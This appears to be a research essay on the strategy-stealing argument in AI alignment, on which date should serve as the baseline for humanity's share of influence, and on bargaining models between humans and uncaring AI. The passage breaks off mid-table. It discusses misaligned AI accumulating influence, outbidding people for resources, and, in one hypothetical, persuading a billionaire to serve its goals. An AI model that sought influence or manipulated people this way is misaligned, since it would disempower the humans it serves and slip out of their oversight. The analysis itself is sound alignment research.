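# Which date should fix humanity's share of influence when aligned AI is meant to preserve it?

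## The strategy-stealing argument and the date it leaves open

According to the strategy-stealing argument in AI alignment, people whose AI systems pursue the goals they intend can keep roughly the share of influence over the long-run future that they start with, even while AI systems with other goals compete against them. People with equally capable AI can copy whatever a hostile system does to gain money or power, so the hostile system never pulls ahead. The best-known form of the argument is in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which builds on a theorem from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Neither Christiano nor Taylor gave a rule for when the start is. The omission is easy to miss because in a worked example the start is wherever the example begins. But judging whether humanity has kept its share requires a reference date, the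 time whose shares count as the ones to keep, and the answer can depend on which date is chosen.

An AI system is aligned, as the term is used here, if it tries to do what its users want, and misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. (Christiano writes "unaligned" for much the same thing.) The stock example of a misaligned system is one whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. Influence covers money, land, computers, political office, reputation and anything else that lets its holder affect how the distant future goes. It is flexible if the holder can decide later what to use it for, as with money in a bank account but not a warehouse full of paperclips. Christiano cares about flexible influence because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. A group's share is its fraction of all the influence there is, so a group can lose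 share without losing anything else if another group's influence grows faster. Measuring this fraction is a serious problem, which both authors leave aside.

### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano's example runs as follows.

1. An unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%.
2. The humans divide into 99 groups with 1% each.
3. Whatever strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence.
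4. So each of the 99 groups can expect to end up with as much influence as the AI.
5. A hundred parties with equal expectations can expect 1% each, which leaves the humans with 99%.

Step 3 is the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory and has nothing to do with espionage. In the comments under the post Wei Dai, who raised many of the objections there, asked how an aligned AI could copy a plan it cannot see. Christiano replied that it need not observe the other system at all. It uses whatever procedure the other system used to find its plan, and its users get the proceeds. ("Strategy matching", which Dai suggested, would have been a clearer name.)

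Christiano concedes that he has no clean argument for step 3, but he gives reasons to find it plausible. What people do now hardly changes which outcomes are possible in the very long run, since astronomical events take millions of millennia and human decisions move the settlement of space by decades. Short of causing extinction, those decisions mostly change how much weight different preferences carry. Today much of that weight comes from control of resources, and plans for gaining resources look easy to copy, because an aligned AI can follow the same plan as an unaligned one and pay the money into a different account. Other plans are harder to copy. If I favour collaborators who share my values, you can copy me only if your values are at least as common as mine, so a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse. A few plans cannot be copied at all. For example, a parliament with obscure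 rules may allow manoeuvres that help only one set of values, in which case the majority can respond by keeping open the option of setting up a different parliament.

Step 3 depends on the AI being aligned. Suppose that every sufficiently smart AI ended up pursuing paperclips. Building a very smart AI would then be an excellent plan for anyone who wanted paperclips but useless to everyone else, and humans would have no AI they could use to copy the strategy.

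Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, including a one-time advantage for AI systems that care more about the far future than people do, but he considers it a good enough approximation to act on while studying the failures. He also told Dai that he meant it as something one assumes for the sake of an argument, as in "under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would lead to an acceptable outcome", so the 99% is conditional on the assumption.

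### Taylor's theorem

The step from equal strategies to equal shares comes from Taylor. She uses a unit-sum game, in which each of *n* players chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed prize. The shares depend on the players' actions and on some fact about the world that the players may not know. No share is negative, and the shares sum to 1. The game is symmetric if relabelling the players only relabels the shares, so that no player has an advantage because of who they are.

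Taylor proved that in any symmetric game of this kind, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for a whole number *k* above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The coalition has to know the outsiders' policy, which is the rule, possibly random, they use to choose actions. It then forms *k* − 1 groups, each exactly as large as the set of outsiders, and each group independently draws its actions from that policy. Any players left over may do as they like. By symmetry, each group has the same expected share, *r*, as the outsiders. The *k* shares can't add up to more than the whole prize, which is 1, so *r* is at most 1/*k* and the coalition gets the rest in expectation. Christiano's example has a hundred players and one outsider, so *k* is 100.

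Taylor's strategy requires humans to coordinate only within groups no bigger than the opponent. She notes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which would spoil any plan that depended on a secret shared by 99% of the world. The groups do need to know what the opponent is doing, and she concedes that "the same action" is hard to define in the real world, because what gains resources in one place may gain nothing in another. They would have to copy the way the opponent turns its circumstances into a plan, and she leaves open how anyone would infer that from its behaviour.

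Two limits of the theorem bear on dates. The first is that the floor moves in steps. A coalition with 90% of the players has a floor of 90%, but one with 85% has a floor of only five sixths, about 83%, and one just short of two thirds has a floor of a half. A commenter pointed out that in some games, coalitions arbitrarily close to two thirds cannot get more than half, so a better proof could not raise the last figure.

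The other limit is that the argument guarantees minorities no useful minimum share, as Taylor showed with a simple, symmetric game. Each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. If 51 players out of 100 secretly agree on a number picked at random, theirs is always the most popular. Each outsider has a one in a thousand chance of naming it, so the 49 outsiders together expect less than a thousandth of the prize.

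### A conclusion that holds from any date

Taylor's game has no calendar dates. The players act once, and then the prize is awarded. The coalition's size at the start of play is an input to the theorem, but how it reached that size is not. Symmetry requires treating players the same whether they bought their place, stole it or received it through someone else's blunder.

So the conclusion ought to be put as a conditional. Write *h*(*t*) for humanity's share at time *t*. Then:

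If the strategy-stealing assumption holds from *t* onward, and people use the strategies it gives them, humanity's expected final share is at least *h*(*t*).

The second clause is needed because the assumption is only that a matching strategy exists, and people may fail to use it. Strictly, the conditional also requires that humans hold a majority at *t*, and the floor lies somewhat below *h*(*t*) between the steps. With these qualifications, the conditional is true of every *t*, so it gives no reason to prefer one date over another.

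Suppose that humans hold all influence in year 0, 99% in year 5, 90% in year 10 and 75% from year 15 on. Someone who applies the argument in year 5 divides humanity into 99 groups of 1% each and derives a floor of 99%. The same reasoning gives a floor of 90% in year 10, with nine groups of 10% each, and 75% in year 15, with three groups of 25% each. All three people reason validly, but in year 20 the person who applied the argument in year 15 will conclude that humanity has kept its share, while the person who applied it in year 5 will conclude that humanity has lost nearly a quarter of its share.

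The earliest date has the highest floor, but this is a reason to choose it only if the assumption held from then on and people acted on it. In that case the expected share never falls and the floor from year 0 covers every later year as well, so the choice of date hardly matters. The choice does matter if humanity's share falls between the dates. This could happen because the AI had a strategy that nobody could copy, because people could have copied it and did not, or because of bad luck, since the floor applies to the expected share and the actual share can end up lower. Whatever the cause, the argument can be applied again from the lower share and is just as valid. So if shares do persist once powerful AI is in use, as the argument implies, they persist at whatever level they had reached by then.

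### Where the authors begin

Christiano's text opens with the unaligned AI already holding its 1%. He does not explain how it got that share, and he does not need to, because he is asking whether a small share must grow.

Mark Xu's *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts earlier, when humanity has 100% of what he calls power, or roughly flexible influence. The fear is that humanity ends up with none. Xu reasons that people would first have to mistakenly hand some power to an AI system that will not give it back, much as an investor might put money into a Ponzi scheme. An investor who loses half her money this way still has the other half, but her share of the total will keep shrinking if the recipient's money grows faster than hers. In Xu's example, she gives $50 of her $100 to a rival firm that triples its money every year while she only doubles hers. After five years she has less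 than 12% of their combined wealth, and after ten less than 2%.

Xu then brings in strategy stealing. If humanity loses 10% of its power to an AI system by mistake, it can divide the remaining 90% into nine chunks of 10%, each of which copies the AI's strategy. By symmetry, each chunk does as well as the AI in expectation, so humanity keeps 90%. Xu gives a parallel example of a hedge fund with a million dollars that accidentally lets $100,000 go to a competitor. It splits the rest into nine funds of $100,000 and keeps 90% of the total.

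Xu measures humanity's share from two different starting points. Early in the essay, humanity "started out with 100% of the power". When he reaches the nine chunks, humanity, "which started out with 90% power", can expect to keep it. Both statements are correct, but the first describes the moment before the mistake and the second the moment after it. Later he considers a paperclip maximizer that receives 10% by accident and calls the loss bad but bounded. He needs the earlier start to count the 10% as a loss and the later one to call that loss bounded.

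Christiano and Xu also classify mistaken handovers to AI differently. In a comment, Christiano worried about people who give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. He called this another failure of strategy-stealing and said it probably belonged on his list. Xu treats a mistaken handover as something that happens before strategy stealing begins. I doubt that they disagree about any facts here. If humanity's share is fixed at a date before the handover, then people have failed to keep their share and the argument has failed, but if the date is after the handover, the loss doesn't count against the argument.

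A third reader, Rohin Shah, asked about the time before Christiano's example. He did so in a draft summary of the essay, which he posted as a comment and then published nearly unchanged in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. He accepted that if people have solved alignment, control 99% of resources and are not fighting among themselves, they will probably go on controlling at least 99%. But he was "a little confused about how we get to this situation". In the futures he usually worries about, people fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, and the unaligned systems take most of the resources. He could think of one route to the 99% world, in which AI improves gradually, with many powerful systems around at once, and people mostly solve alignment but a few unaligned systems still appear through accident or malice.

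Shah's puzzle is a more serious objection than its mild tone suggests, because no choice of *t* gives the argument any force in the futures he fears. If *t* is before deployment, humans hold all the influence, but the argument's assumption is false from then on because they have no aligned AI to copy strategies with. If *t* is after the takeover, humans are a minority, for whom Taylor's theorem guarantees no useful minimum. The 99% in Christiano's example therefore assumes a date by which much has already gone right.

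One version of the idea, in Evan Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), has no date. It defines compatibility as a property of a single AI system or training procedure. To test a procedure, one would use it to train a system for each goal that people might actually want to give an AI, then measure how hard each system optimizes for its goal. Hubinger measures this in bits. A system has ten bits of optimization power if it does as well as a random pick from the best 1/1024 of the available actions, with simpler policies weighted more heavily. The procedure is compatible with strategy-stealing if the scores vary little from goal to goal. Hubinger imagines an AI that faithfully obeys the head of Google but is much better at making the company money than at leaving the world in a good state. Its user might give it a great deal of power to pursue the first goal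 and find that this came at the expense of the second.

That is a useful test of a training method, and it doesn't require knowing anyone's starting share of influence, so it cannot show whether humanity has kept its share. Humans could hold 99% of influence in one world and 60% in another even if both worlds used the same perfectly even-handed training procedure. To tell whether humans had lost influence in either world, one would still need to know what share they held at an earlier date, and which date to use.

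## What a reference date does, and three rules for setting it

People use a group's past share of influence either as a starting point for predicting its later share or as a standard for judging whether its later share is what it ought to be. Both uses can involve the same date and the same number. Because the word "keep" fits both, "Humanity will keep its 90%" can mean that the figure won't change or that humanity will have suffered no loss worth complaining about.

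### From forecast to verdict

An argument can slide from one use to the other without any step looking wrong:

1. Once people have aligned AI, shares of influence persist.
2. Humans held 90% of influence when they got it.
3. So humans will end up with about 90%.
4. So humans will have kept their share.
5. So the outcome is acceptable.

The first three lines are a forecast, and line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. Line 4 adds nothing if "their share" means the 90% in line 2. But line 5 follows only if "their share" means the share humans ought to have, and nothing in the forecast shows that they ought to have 90%. Someone who thinks humans ought to have 100% can accept the forecast and still object to the outcome. The missing premise is that the day people got aligned AI is the right day to judge by. This premise is easy to overlook because line 2 already uses that date for the forecast.

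Wei Dai noticed a similar slip in the comments under Christiano's 2019 essay. Christiano had spoken of using the strategy-stealing assumption to argue that an outcome would be acceptable. Dai replied that this requires the stronger assumption that the universe and human values are such that capturing the influence leads to an acceptable outcome. He thought that people, himself included, were "equivocating back and forth" between the two assumptions, and he suggested separate terms. Dai was worried that influence might not get people what they want, and was not thinking about dates. But whether an outcome is acceptable also depends on how much influence is enough, and it is tempting to use a past share as the answer.

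The two starting points in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* differ in the same way. Xu uses the earlier one as a standard when he writes that keeping only half of humanity's power would be half as good as keeping all of it, and he uses the later one to begin his forecast. Using two dates this way is fine, provided that outcomes are still judged against the earlier one.

The starting date of a forecast can be factually wrong. If shares persist only once aligned AI is in wide use, a forecast that starts ten years earlier will miss any changes in shares during those ten years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, offer a definition that could help find the right date. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) They call a feature of the long-run future locked in at a given time if there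 was notable uncertainty about it before that time and much less afterwards. They allow that values might settle gradually, with no sharp date of lock-in. Even a sharp date would not show what ought to have happened, since human extinction is one of their examples of lock-in.

### Why old fortunes washed out and new ones may not

The date would matter much less if influence faded as it has in the past. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) observed that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had only a small or unpredictable effect on the world today, and argued that AI could change this. He presented this as a prediction rather than a recommendation, writing that "I'm just trying to understand what is likely to happen."

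Christiano began with a deliberately naive model, in which whoever controls resources now controls whatever those resources produce. He preferred to ask which values control resources, rather than which people, because a person has conflicting aims. A value, whether a grand ideal or one person's self-interest, controls a resource if someone is using the resource to serve it.

Write *W*(*t*) for the resources that serve some value at time *t*, and *g* for the rate of return, which is the same for everyone. If people reinvest everything, then

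*W*(*t* + 1) = (1 + *g*) × *W*(*t*).

If everyone earns the same rate of return and reinvests all of it, each value's resources grow by the same factor as the total, so a value with 1% of the world's resources still has 1% a century later. A value's share shrinks if its holders spend some of their returns while others reinvest everything. Suppose two values start with half of everything each and earn 10% a year, but the holders of one spend half of what they earn. After 50 years, that value has only about 9% of the total. In the long run, the values with the most patient holders have nearly everything, and the distribution then stops changing.

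History has not gone this way, and Christiano's main explanation is that the most important resources have been people, whom nobody can control from one generation to the next. A rich person dies and leaves the money to heirs or managers whose values differ a little from hers, and their successors' values differ a little more. A value that 1% of people hold today may be more or less common in the next generation. Most of the world's income also goes to workers as wages rather than to owners of capital, so Christiano estimated that someone who owns 1% of all capital earns only about 0.3% of world output. Governments are likely to tax or confiscate a large part of that 0.3%.

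Old fortunes can still have a small effect after six centuries. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared people in Florence's 1427 tax survey with people who had the same surnames in the city's 2011 tax records. They estimated that descending from a family at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427, rather than the 10th, goes with about 5% higher earnings today. For real wealth, the difference is 12%. The direction of these effects is predictable, but their size probably overstates how much influence lasted in Christiano's sense, because someone who inherits a Florentine banker's money may share none of the banker's aims.

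Christiano then supposed that cheap machine intelligence drives human wages below what a person can live on. Humans would still matter as owners and decision-makers, but no longer as workers. In that world, most of the old causes of decay weaken. Owners can probably, in time, choose their machines' values, and the machines can pass those values on to their successors. Someone with 1% of the world's resources also owns about 1% of the machines, so she collects about 1% of the income from labour as well as from capital. She can appoint a machine manager that shares her values exactly and never needs to retire.

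His argument about redistribution is weaker. He suggested that machines might win political representation, in which case a value backed by 1% of the machines would be at no special risk from taxation. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect redistribution to become easier, as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep their earnings to reward work. But they also expect owners to move capital abroad more readily, so taxing it would require strong international coordination.

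Christiano called the likely result a "crystallization" of influence, which he found plausible though far from certain. He added that the transition to machine intelligence might also move a great deal of influence, perhaps much of it to machines with alien values. The reference date matters because of this combination. If influence first moves a long way and then stops moving, shares before the transition will be very different from shares after it, and the later ones may last. The date would matter little in the long run if shares never lasted, and not at all if they had always persisted, since every date would then give the same answer.

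More recent work supports parts of this picture. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. Death is one of the forces that have kept history from settling, but its importance is hard to judge. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. A later Forethought essay, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, describes a more durable kind of property. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could in principle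 hold them indefinitely. Some might trade or give theirs away, but the final allocation would still depend heavily on the first.

Trammell and Patel give the economic version. In the past, accumulating capital made labour scarcer by comparison, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital. This correction disappears once robots can replace workers. They argue that without heavy redistribution, almost everything will then go to "those who are wealthiest when the transition occurs, or their heirs", and specifically to those among them who save most and invest for the highest long-run returns. People with little capital may do worse than Christiano's naive model suggests, since the rich tend to save more and have access to better investments.

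Trammell and Patel use the shares people hold at the transition to forecast who will be rich, and they propose a steep global tax on capital for anyone who wants to prevent that result. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, treat the savings people have during the transition as a reason to compare schemes for redistribution, because people with little saved could be unable to support themselves afterwards. Neither pair of writers treats the starting shares as a standard or an entitlement.

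There are also doubts about the forecast. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that owning the capital at the start will not by default keep humans in charge of a competitive AI economy. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, argues that AI systems would find it very difficult to do business without property rights, but would end up with all the capital if they had them, even if the law went on protecting what humans own. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* makes the broader complaint that economists who write about this period tend to change a few parameters and assume that the structure of society stays the same.

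If the doubters are right, a starting share is a poor predictor of the final one. It could still serve as a standard, and the choice of date would then matter even more, because shares that keep changing end up further from where they started.

### The three rules in symbols

In the three rules below, *s*(*t*) is a group's share of influence at time *t*, and *b*(*t*) is the baseline against which a critic judges that share. The shares of all groups add up to 100%.

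- **Early baseline:** *b*(*t*) = *s*(*E*), where *E* is a fixed date before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.
- **Deployment baseline:** *b*(*t*) = *s*(*D*), where *D* is the date when powerful AI was first deployed.
- **Rolling baseline:** *b*(*t*) = *s*(*t* − 1), the share one period before.

The group's shortfall is *b*(*t*) − *s*(*t*), and a negative shortfall is a gain. Under the early and deployment rules, a loss counts until the group recovers it. The rolling rule stops counting each loss after one period.

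All three baselines are shares that a group really held at some time, even if nobody measured them well. A counterfactual baseline is different. It is the share that the group would have held at time *t* if nobody had built AI, and a critic can only estimate it. (It resembles the no-interaction baseline in bargaining theory, which is what each party would have had if they had never dealt with one another.)

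Past and counterfactual shares differ whenever influence was already shifting for reasons other than AI. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8% of corporate capital in the United States in 2000 and hold 19% today, largely because more of a firm's value now lies in assets such as proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to price. Some of that shift would presumably have happened without AI. A critic who uses the shares of 2000 as the baseline counts the whole change, while one who uses a counterfactual baseline counts only the part that AI caused.

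### One present, three shortfalls

Suppose three groups hold all the influence in the world: AI developers (the people who own and run the companies that build the most capable AI), misaligned AI systems, and the public (everyone else). The figures below are invented percentages of all influence.

| | Early date | Deployment | One period ago | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 99 | 80 | 61 | 60 |
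| AI developers | 1 | 18 | 29.5 | 30 |
| Misaligned AI | 0 | 2 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Humanity (public and developers) | 100 | 98 | 90.5 | 90 |

Subtracting the last column from each of the others gives the shortfalls, in percentage points.

| | Early baseline | Deployment baseline | Rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Public | 39 | 20 | 1 |
| AI developers | −29 | −12 | −0.5 |

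If the strategy-stealing argument works from now on, humanity can expect to keep about 90% of all influence in every column. Depending on the baseline, that counts as a loss of anywhere from ten percentage points to half a point.

The public's position depends even more on the rule. The public holds 60% in both cases, but that is 39 points short by the early baseline and one point short by the rolling baseline. The rule also affects who seems to have taken the public's influence. Of the 39 points lost since the early date, 29 went to developers and 10 to misaligned AI, so most of the loss is a transfer from some humans to others. Of the 20 points lost since deployment, 12 went to developers and 8 to misaligned AI. In the last period, the two gained equally. A critic who uses the early baseline would therefore probably worry most about developers, while one who looks only at the last period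 would have as much reason to worry about misaligned AI.

A counterfactual baseline would change the figures again. If the developers' other businesses would have raised their share from 1% to 3% by now even without AI, the public would have held 97%, and its shortfall would be 37 points instead of 39. Humanity's shortfall would still be 10 points, because no AI system has any influence in a world without AI.

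### Early dates that all give the same answer

The choice among early dates therefore makes no difference for humanity as a whole. If humanity has all the power today, as Xu assumes, it also had all the power in 1900 and 2000, so each of these years gives the same baseline of about 100%. The baseline is lower only at dates when AI systems already hold some influence of their own, as they do at deployment in the example.

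An early reference date can divide influence among people very differently from a recent one. Trammell and Patel report that for about the last 75 years the world's poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. Insofar as income measures influence, people in the poorest countries would generally do better with a recent baseline than with one from 1950. Owners of private firms in the United States would also prefer today's share of corporate capital to their share in 2000.

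The same holds in the example. Suppose the early date were a few years later, when the developers already held 5% and misaligned AI still held nothing. The public's shortfall would drop from 39 points to 35, while humanity's would still be 10.

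## Freezing shares before transformative AI

The first argument for the early baseline is that nobody yet holds influence gained through powerful AI on its reference date, so nobody can use the rule to protect such gains. Suppose a company wins a tenth of the world's influence by building powerful AI and then proposes that everyone keep what they have. The proposal sounds modest if the reference date falls after the gain, but with an earlier date the company has to explain why it should keep the tenth.

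An early date also keeps slow losses visible. If misaligned AI systems take one percentage point of influence from humanity every year for 20 years, no single year's loss looks alarming, but by the end humanity's share is 20 points below the early baseline.

The rule is easy to apply to humanity as a whole, because humanity's share before transformative AI is 100%. Applying it to individuals is harder, because it requires deciding how much influence different people held and whether those shares deserve protection.

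### Old wrongs, new people and old trends

The World Inequality Lab estimates that the richest tenth of adults receive 53% of the world's income and the poorest half receive 8%. Wealth is more concentrated, with the richest tenth owning three quarters and the poorest half owning 2%, according to the summary in People's Archive of Rural India's *World Inequality Report 2026*. Insofar as wealth measures influence, an early baseline with these shares would be met if the poorest half ended up with 2%. Some of the fortunes at the top began with conquest or slavery, but preserving these shares would treat a stolen estate the same as a purchased one if the theft came before the reference date.

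Inequality may also become harder to escape. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from another blog, No Set Gauge, that once AI does all labour, including entrepreneurship, nobody can rise by taking a job or founding a company. Everyone would also have about equally good AI investment advice, so unequal fortunes would grow at about the same rate. A poor family could then keep its early share exactly but have no way to increase it.

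A defender of the early baseline could correct the shares for past injustice before freezing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes accounts of reparation on which the heirs of an injustice's victims inherit a claim to redress. On such an account, the baseline ought to include any unmet claims the heirs held on the reference date. But someone would have to decide which claims are still valid after several centuries, so a record of who had what would no longer be enough to apply the rule.

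People born after the reference date raise a different problem. On the diachronic notion of harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, an action harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she was before. Someone born ten years after the date had no share on that date, so she cannot have lost one. Comparing her with how she would have fared without AI hardly helps, because anything as disruptive as AI changes who meets whom and when they have children, and most people born long afterwards would never have existed without it. (The encyclopedia cites a European Commission estimate that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births.) Some philosophers therefore prefer a threshold, on which an action harms a person if it leaves her below the level she ought to have, whether or not she existed beforehand. This accommodates people not yet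 born, but the threshold is a level of welfare and does little to determine anyone's share of influence.

An early baseline leaves open who holds the shares after people die and others are born. In a group of ten, for example, each person holds 10% of influence on the reference date. Later, one of them dies and two children are born. If the frozen shares belong to individuals, the children are entitled to nothing and 10% still belongs to the person who died. If shares pass to heirs, the children's portion depends on who their parents are. If only the group's total counts, eleven people hold 100% between them, and an equal split gives each about 9.1%. Each of the nine survivors then has almost one percentage point less than before, though the group's total is unchanged.

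Philosophers disagree about whether the dead woman has any rights. On one theory, a person has a right only if she can exercise it, which rules out the dead. On a rival theory, the right only has to protect one of her interests, and people do seem to have interests in what happens after they die. Choosing among these answers requires a theory of justice between generations, which setting a date does not provide.

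The early baseline also protects shares that would have shrunk anyway. Suppose a region holds 30% of influence on the reference date, and its share would have fallen to 20% without AI but falls to 22% with it. The region is 8 points short by the early baseline but 2 points ahead by a counterfactual baseline. Restoring its 30% would mean taking 8 points from other regions, which together already have less than they would have had without AI.

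### Drift among people and drift toward AI

Influence also moves between values as one generation replaces another. In Christiano's 2014 model, this is much of the reason old fortunes dissipated. A baseline that froze the share of each value, instead of each person or group, would count this movement as loss. Utilitarianism as a movement is less than three centuries old, so a freeze in 1500 would have given it no share.

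Yet it seems reasonable to accept this kind of change and still object when influence passes to a misaligned AI. Christiano values flexible influence because people do not yet know what they want. Someone who shares that reason expects to change her mind, and she has reason to let her grandchildren keep thinking about questions she left open. They will start from much the same needs and feelings as she did, and from arguments she would recognise. A paperclip maximizer would not be continuing her inquiry, because it would use the influence for a goal that nobody reached by thinking about what is worth wanting.

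John Rawls's principle for how much each generation should save for the next supports the same distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a generation should follow the principle it would want all earlier generations to have followed. Few people today would want the people of 1500 to have fixed their values permanently, so few can consistently fix today's values. Few would want the people of 1500 to have handed the future to a paperclip maximizer either, so the same reasoning counts against doing that now.

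The distinction is partly one of degree. A human culture could come to glorify war and slavery, and an AI that learned from human writing might share much of human moral thinking even if its goals were not the ones its developers intended. If such an AI's values were closer to what people would endorse on reflection than their own descendants' values were, the argument from continuity would favour the AI. But people have seen many generations succeed one another and have much less evidence about what a misaligned AI would value.

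The early baseline can allow for human drift by freezing only the split between people and misaligned AI. It fixes humanity's total share at 100% but lets the division among people change, so the rule no longer protects old injustices or depends on what a newborn held before she was born. However, it also allows AI developers to take influence from the public, since both are human. It can count some losses late, because it tracks who holds influence and not what they use it for. If a misaligned AI persuades a billionaire to devote her fortune to its goals, humanity's share does not change until she gives the money away.

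### Keeping a share and keeping a standard of living

People can lose most of their share and live as well as before. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a simple model of this. There is one unit of resources, which humans and AI divide. If humans get a share *x*, their payoff is

*u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*sx*),

where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises fast at first and then levels off below 1. Before AI, humans have all the resources and *s* is 1, so their payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. AI raises *s*. Humans are back at their old payoff when *sx* = 1, which means that a share of 1/*s* is enough.

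If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans with a tenth of them are exactly as well off as before. A critic who applies the early baseline to shares would still find a shortfall of 90 percentage points, although human welfare has not fallen. With a fifth of the resources, humans would have a payoff of about 0.86 and be clearly better off than before AI, even though they would have lost 80% of their share.

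Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds a similar split for workers. He assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Wages then settle at or below the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. On average they are higher than before AGI, but labour's share of national income falls to zero because computing grows without limit and the human workforce does not. By the estimates he uses, a brain performs at most about 10^18 operations per second, while all the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then make up less than one part in 10^26 of the total. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), labour's share falls in every canonical model of automation and growth if automation goes far enough. A falling labour share need not reduce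 humanity's share of influence, because people may own the computers. But someone who lives on her wages could earn more than before and still lose almost all of her share of the world's income.

Whether people's share of influence or their absolute wealth matters depends on what they want influence for. A tenth of a far more productive world may be plenty for food, housing and medicine. But if people want a say in how the rest of the universe turns out, they have lost nine tenths of that say, and higher productivity does not restore it. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* treats half of humanity's power as worth only half as much as all of it. If that is right, no rise in living standards makes up for a lost share.

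Mohseni assumes that the payoff levels off, and his result depends heavily on that assumption. In his robustness checks, he tries a payoff that rises linearly with the share, while leaving the pre-AI payoff at 0.632. Humans then need 63% of the resources to be as well off as before, however productive AI makes them. In another variant, people value both consumption and the ability to correct the AI. If no gain in consumption can make up for losing all control, an AI that keeps everyone in luxury but ignores their objections still leaves them worse off than before it existed.

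### What bargaining guarantees

Mohseni's central result is that bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. This can be well below what it had before the two sides met, so even if AI needs people, they may not keep their old standard of living. An AI that outbids people for land and energy reduces what they would get if bargaining failed, even without any fighting.

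He writes the human disagreement point as (1 − *δ*) × 0.632, where *δ* is the fraction of the pre-AI payoff that humans lose if talks fail. The agreement is the division that maximizes

(human gain)^(1 − *p*) × (AI gain)^*p*,

where each side measures its gain from its disagreement point and *p*, between 0 and 1, is the AI's bargaining power. The model makes no claim about what goes on inside an AI. It requires only that AI systems behave as if they pursue goals.

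As *p* approaches 1, an AI that does not care about people gives them as little as it can. It has to give them at least their disagreement payoff and, while it depends on their work, enough resources to keep working. Suppose that *s* is 10, that failed talks would halve humans' pre-AI payoff, and that humans need 5% of resources to keep working. Their disagreement payoff is then about 0.32, while 5% of resources gives them a payoff of about 0.39, so they get 0.39. Both sides prefer this to no deal, yet humans get only about 62% of their pre-AI payoff.

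His Proposition 1 gives the condition under which any deal could do better. Write *θ* for the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. If the AI cooperates and leaves humans a share *x*, it has the remaining 1 − *x* to work with at full productivity. If it works alone, it has everything but is only *θ* times as productive. So an uncaring AI gains from cooperation only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. Humans need more than *x_h* = 1/*s* to beat their old payoff and at least *x̄* to keep working. A division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other therefore exists exactly when

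*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x_h*).

With the figures above, the AI's independence has to stay below 90%. This limit does not depend on how capable the AI is, because capability raises its output with and without people in the same proportion.

By the same reasoning, a share is much harder to protect than a standard of living. An uncaring AI gains by leaving humans 90% of resources only if its independence is below 10%. It would never gain by leaving them 100%, because then it would have nothing. An early baseline, which would give humans 100%, therefore cannot rest on trade with such an AI.

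Threats can add to human leverage. If people can impose a loss equal to a fraction *γ* of the AI's full output when talks fail, the AI will give up that much more to reach a deal. Once the AI is fully independent, humans can get more than *x_h* only if *γ* is greater than *x_h*. Suppose they could destroy 20 units of output. That is 20% of what an AI with an output of 100 can produce, enough to secure the 10% they need, but only 2% if the AI can produce 1,000.

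Even when a good deal exists, people may not get it. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. The condition in Proposition 1 held for 62% of them, but the agreement left both sides better off in only 37% when the AI had no alignment. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges he sampled, and he warns against reading them as probabilities.

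### How much the AI would have to care

Once an AI can do without people and they have no effective threat, what they get depends on how much it cares about them. Mohseni represents this by *α*, the weight that the AI puts on the human payoff, with 1 − *α* on its own goal. An AI of capability *κ* gives up *κx* of its own goal by leaving humans a share *x*. To prefer restoring the pre-AI payoff *b* to leaving them nothing, it needs *αb* to exceed (1 − *α*)*κx*. Rearranging gives the bound in Proposition 3: the required *α* is at least

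*κx* / (*κx* + *b*).

The first row of the table applies this to *x* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.632. The second gives his exact requirement when the AI has all the bargaining power. The third applies the same inequality to a 90% share, which is worth almost 1 to humans in this model.

| Capability *κ* | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI payoff (10% share), at least | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
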